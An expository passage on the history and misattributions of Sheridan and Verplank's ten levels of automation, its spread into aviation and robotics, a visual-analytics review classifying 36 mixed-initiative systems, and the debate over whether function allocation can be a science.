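*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of data analysis software, also takes the scale from the 2000 paper. For the earlier work, it cites a 1978 conference paper that Sheridan and Verplank wrote with Brooks. The conference paper and the report are easy to confuse because their titles are almost the same. The conference paper describes SUPERMAN and explains how a person and a computer can share or trade control.

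Sheridan and Verplank's scale had all ten levels in 1978, but Cummings writes that the framework "was later expanded to include 10" levels, and the handbook chapter that discusses the Patriot system credits Parasuraman with the expansion. The chapter also states that people can accept or veto the computer's solutions at levels seven to ten, although the veto ends at level six in every ten-level version.

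Miller makes the opposite mistake. He knows that Sheridan's first scale had ten levels, but dates it nine years too late, calling it "Sheridan's original (1987)" version. He may have been thinking of a later publication by Sheridan.

The wrong date does little to weaken Miller's argument, which is about authority rather than history. Crediting the ten levels to Parasuraman is more misleading, because it suggests that the scale began as part of a general model of automation. Readers who believe this have no reason to look for the undersea report, so they will miss the scale's columns, its arrows and its limit to a single decision.

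### Why did the short list spread?

No study has tested why this scale became the standard, so the explanations rest on indirect evidence. The best supported is that the short list was convenient. Johnson and colleagues observe that people often cite the 1978 report but usually condense its table, and authors in several fields have reprinted the ten lines. These fit in a corner of a page, while the original takes three pages. Convenience cannot be the whole explanation, because Endsley and Kaber's ten levels also fit in a short table but did not become the standard.

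The 2000 paper made the list part of a method intended to help with design, an advantage that other short scales lacked. Cummings explains that this would appeal to engineers because many have had little training in how people work with complex systems, and they want clear criteria, preferably numerical ones. A numbered list looks like such a criterion, even though its numbers only show the order of the levels.

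Cummings also provides the best evidence for the role of teaching. After more than ten years of training engineers and computer scientists to consider people early in a design, she wrote that the levels had helped such professionals picture their choices and given them a language for discussing competing approaches. But this is one teacher's experience, and she had found a different diagram more useful, which shows which tasks suit computers and which suit people as uncertainty increases.

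The claim that the original was hard to find has weaker support. A government catalogue listed Sheridan and Verplank's report in 1978, so researchers could learn that it existed. The National Technical Reports Library now offers it as a free download, but before such downloads existed, getting a 188-page technical report probably took more effort than finding a journal article in a university library. Authors may have made mistakes about its date and contents because they had not seen it, but they could also have had a copy and not checked it.

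Sheridan's standing may have helped, though there is no direct evidence that people adopted the scale because of his reputation. He was a professor at MIT, a president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society and a member of the US National Academy of Engineering. He published versions of the scale for different readers over more than 30 years, which is good evidence that he kept it in circulation.

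The list also came into use in aviation. Parasuraman and Wickens had worked on a 1998 book about automation in air traffic control before they wrote the 2000 paper with Sheridan. In a 2014 magazine article, Sheridan applied the levels to an old argument about whether pilots and controllers should stay "in the loop". He argued that this was a choice of level rather than a yes-or-no question, and noted that tools at levels two to five were beginning to appear on controllers' workstations. This shows that the scale was useful in aviation, but not that aviation spread it to other fields.

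Roboticists adopted the scale too. Johnson and colleagues write that the levels have strongly influenced how robot designers think, and they quote a survey of human-robot research that treats the idea as central. They find this odd because the levels describe how independent a machine is, while people who work with robots need to know how they and the robots depend on each other.

### Thirty-six systems and five levels

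Researchers now apply the list well beyond undersea work. Monadjemi and colleagues, for example, used it in a review of visual analytics, which combines interactive charts with automatic analysis. They found 36 systems whose authors described them as "mixed-initiative", meaning that both the person and the computer contribute to the work. They classified each system by its level of automation, among other things.

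Only five of the ten levels appeared. The reviewers describe them in words, which correspond to these numbers in the 2000 list:

| Level | Example from the review |
|---|---|
| 2 | A planning tool offers all its search methods, and the user chooses among them |
| 3 | Dupo, a tool for adapting charts to different screens, suggests several designs |
| 4 | A simpler part of Dupo suggests a single next step |
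| 5 | A tool for sorting documents by topic proposes merging or splitting groups, and does so if the user accepts |
| 7 | Voyager chooses all the details of a chart and shows it to the user |

Level three was the most common. The review gives the number of systems at that level as 20 of 36 (56%) in one place and 18 of 36 (50%) in another.

The reviewers suggest that designers preferred to keep analysts in control, and that earlier software was not capable enough to do more. They expect more capable AI to make higher levels practical. But the way they chose the systems explains some of the gaps. They reviewed systems to which both the person and the computer contribute, so they could hardly have found any at level one, where the computer offers no assistance, or at level ten, where it ignores the person.

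The nature of visual analytics explains why some other levels are missing. Level six is useful when waiting for an answer would do harm, but an analyst choosing a chart can usually wait. Levels eight and nine depend on whether the computer reports what it has done, and in visual analytics the user usually sees the result on the screen without asking. The five missing levels may therefore not all be opportunities that designers have overlooked.

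A time limit does not by itself put a system at level six. The document-sorting tool, for example, gives users a certain time to accept or decline each proposal, but it acts only if they accept, so it is at level five. It would be at level six if it kept the same proposal and time limit but merged the groups whenever users failed to respond.

One number may not describe a whole system such as Dupo, whose parts work at different levels. Voyager's history is also a reason not to treat a higher level as progress. Its successor, Voyager 2, chose only some of a chart's details and let users set the rest, so that they could express their preferences. The reviewers write that designers should choose the right level for the task and its users rather than the highest one.

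Classifying the systems required judgement, so two reviewers coded each paper separately and then discussed their differences. They measured their initial agreement by dividing the number of labels both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If one reviewer labels a system "a few options" and "one option", and the other chooses only "a few options", the agreement is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. Agreement ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 across the features they coded. They settled the remaining disagreements by going back to the papers.

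Monadjemi and colleagues used the ten levels without the four stages that had been the reason for reprinting them in 2000. They sorted the kinds of work into categories from their own field: data, models, visualisations and decisions. The list had earlier lost its columns and title, which the four stages had replaced. The reviewers still found in the levels a common vocabulary for comparing 36 very different tools, a more modest use than choosing a design.

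### Can function allocation become a science?

Sheridan came to doubt that anyone could calculate the right division of work. At a conference in 1997 he organised and chaired a debate on whether designers could ever allocate functions between people and machines rationally. Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues (1998) recount in *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* that Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew argued that designers could not, and David Woods and Peter Hancock argued that they could. Because Sheridan was the chair, the debate shows his interest in the question but not which side he favoured.

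In 2000, Sheridan published a paper with Parasuraman and Wickens that offered an objective basis for choosing what to automate. That same year he published *Function allocation*, subtitled "algorithm, alchemy or apostasy?", which is probably where he remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The two publications are compatible if the "objective basis" only helps designers compare their choices, but they conflict if designers expect it to determine what to automate.

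In a later special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which EE World Online summarised, Sheridan argued more plainly that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

A shortage of data is one reason to agree with him. Jamieson and Skraaning cite Price's 1985 objection that methods of function allocation assumed designers would have large amounts of data on human performance. The data would also have to match the conditions of each new design. For the pipeline valve, a designer would need to know how quickly operators judge a leak with that display, over that link, while supervising that number of vehicles. If the company changed the display, the designer would have to measure again.

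The 2000 framework has four stages with ten levels each, which allows 10,000 combinations. Most would make no sense, but if only one in a hundred were worth testing, that would still leave 100. Comparing them all with 20 operators each would take 2,000 people, and the results would apply to only one task.

Contributors to the special issue discussed an article by David Kaber, who had tested levels of automation with Endsley in the 1990s. Kaber reviewed criticisms of such scales, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning went further than Sheridan and wrote that the whole approach was "approaching a crisis". John Lee thought designers of automated vehicles would learn more by combining several perspectives than by refining the question of who does what.

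Wickens (2017) was more hopeful, arguing in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simpler or more elaborate versions of the model could answer some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. His model treats the degree of automation as a trade-off, so a designer could use it to predict the likely gains and losses from a change without expecting it to identify the best design. Sheridan's objection applies much more to identifying the best design than to predicting gains and losses.
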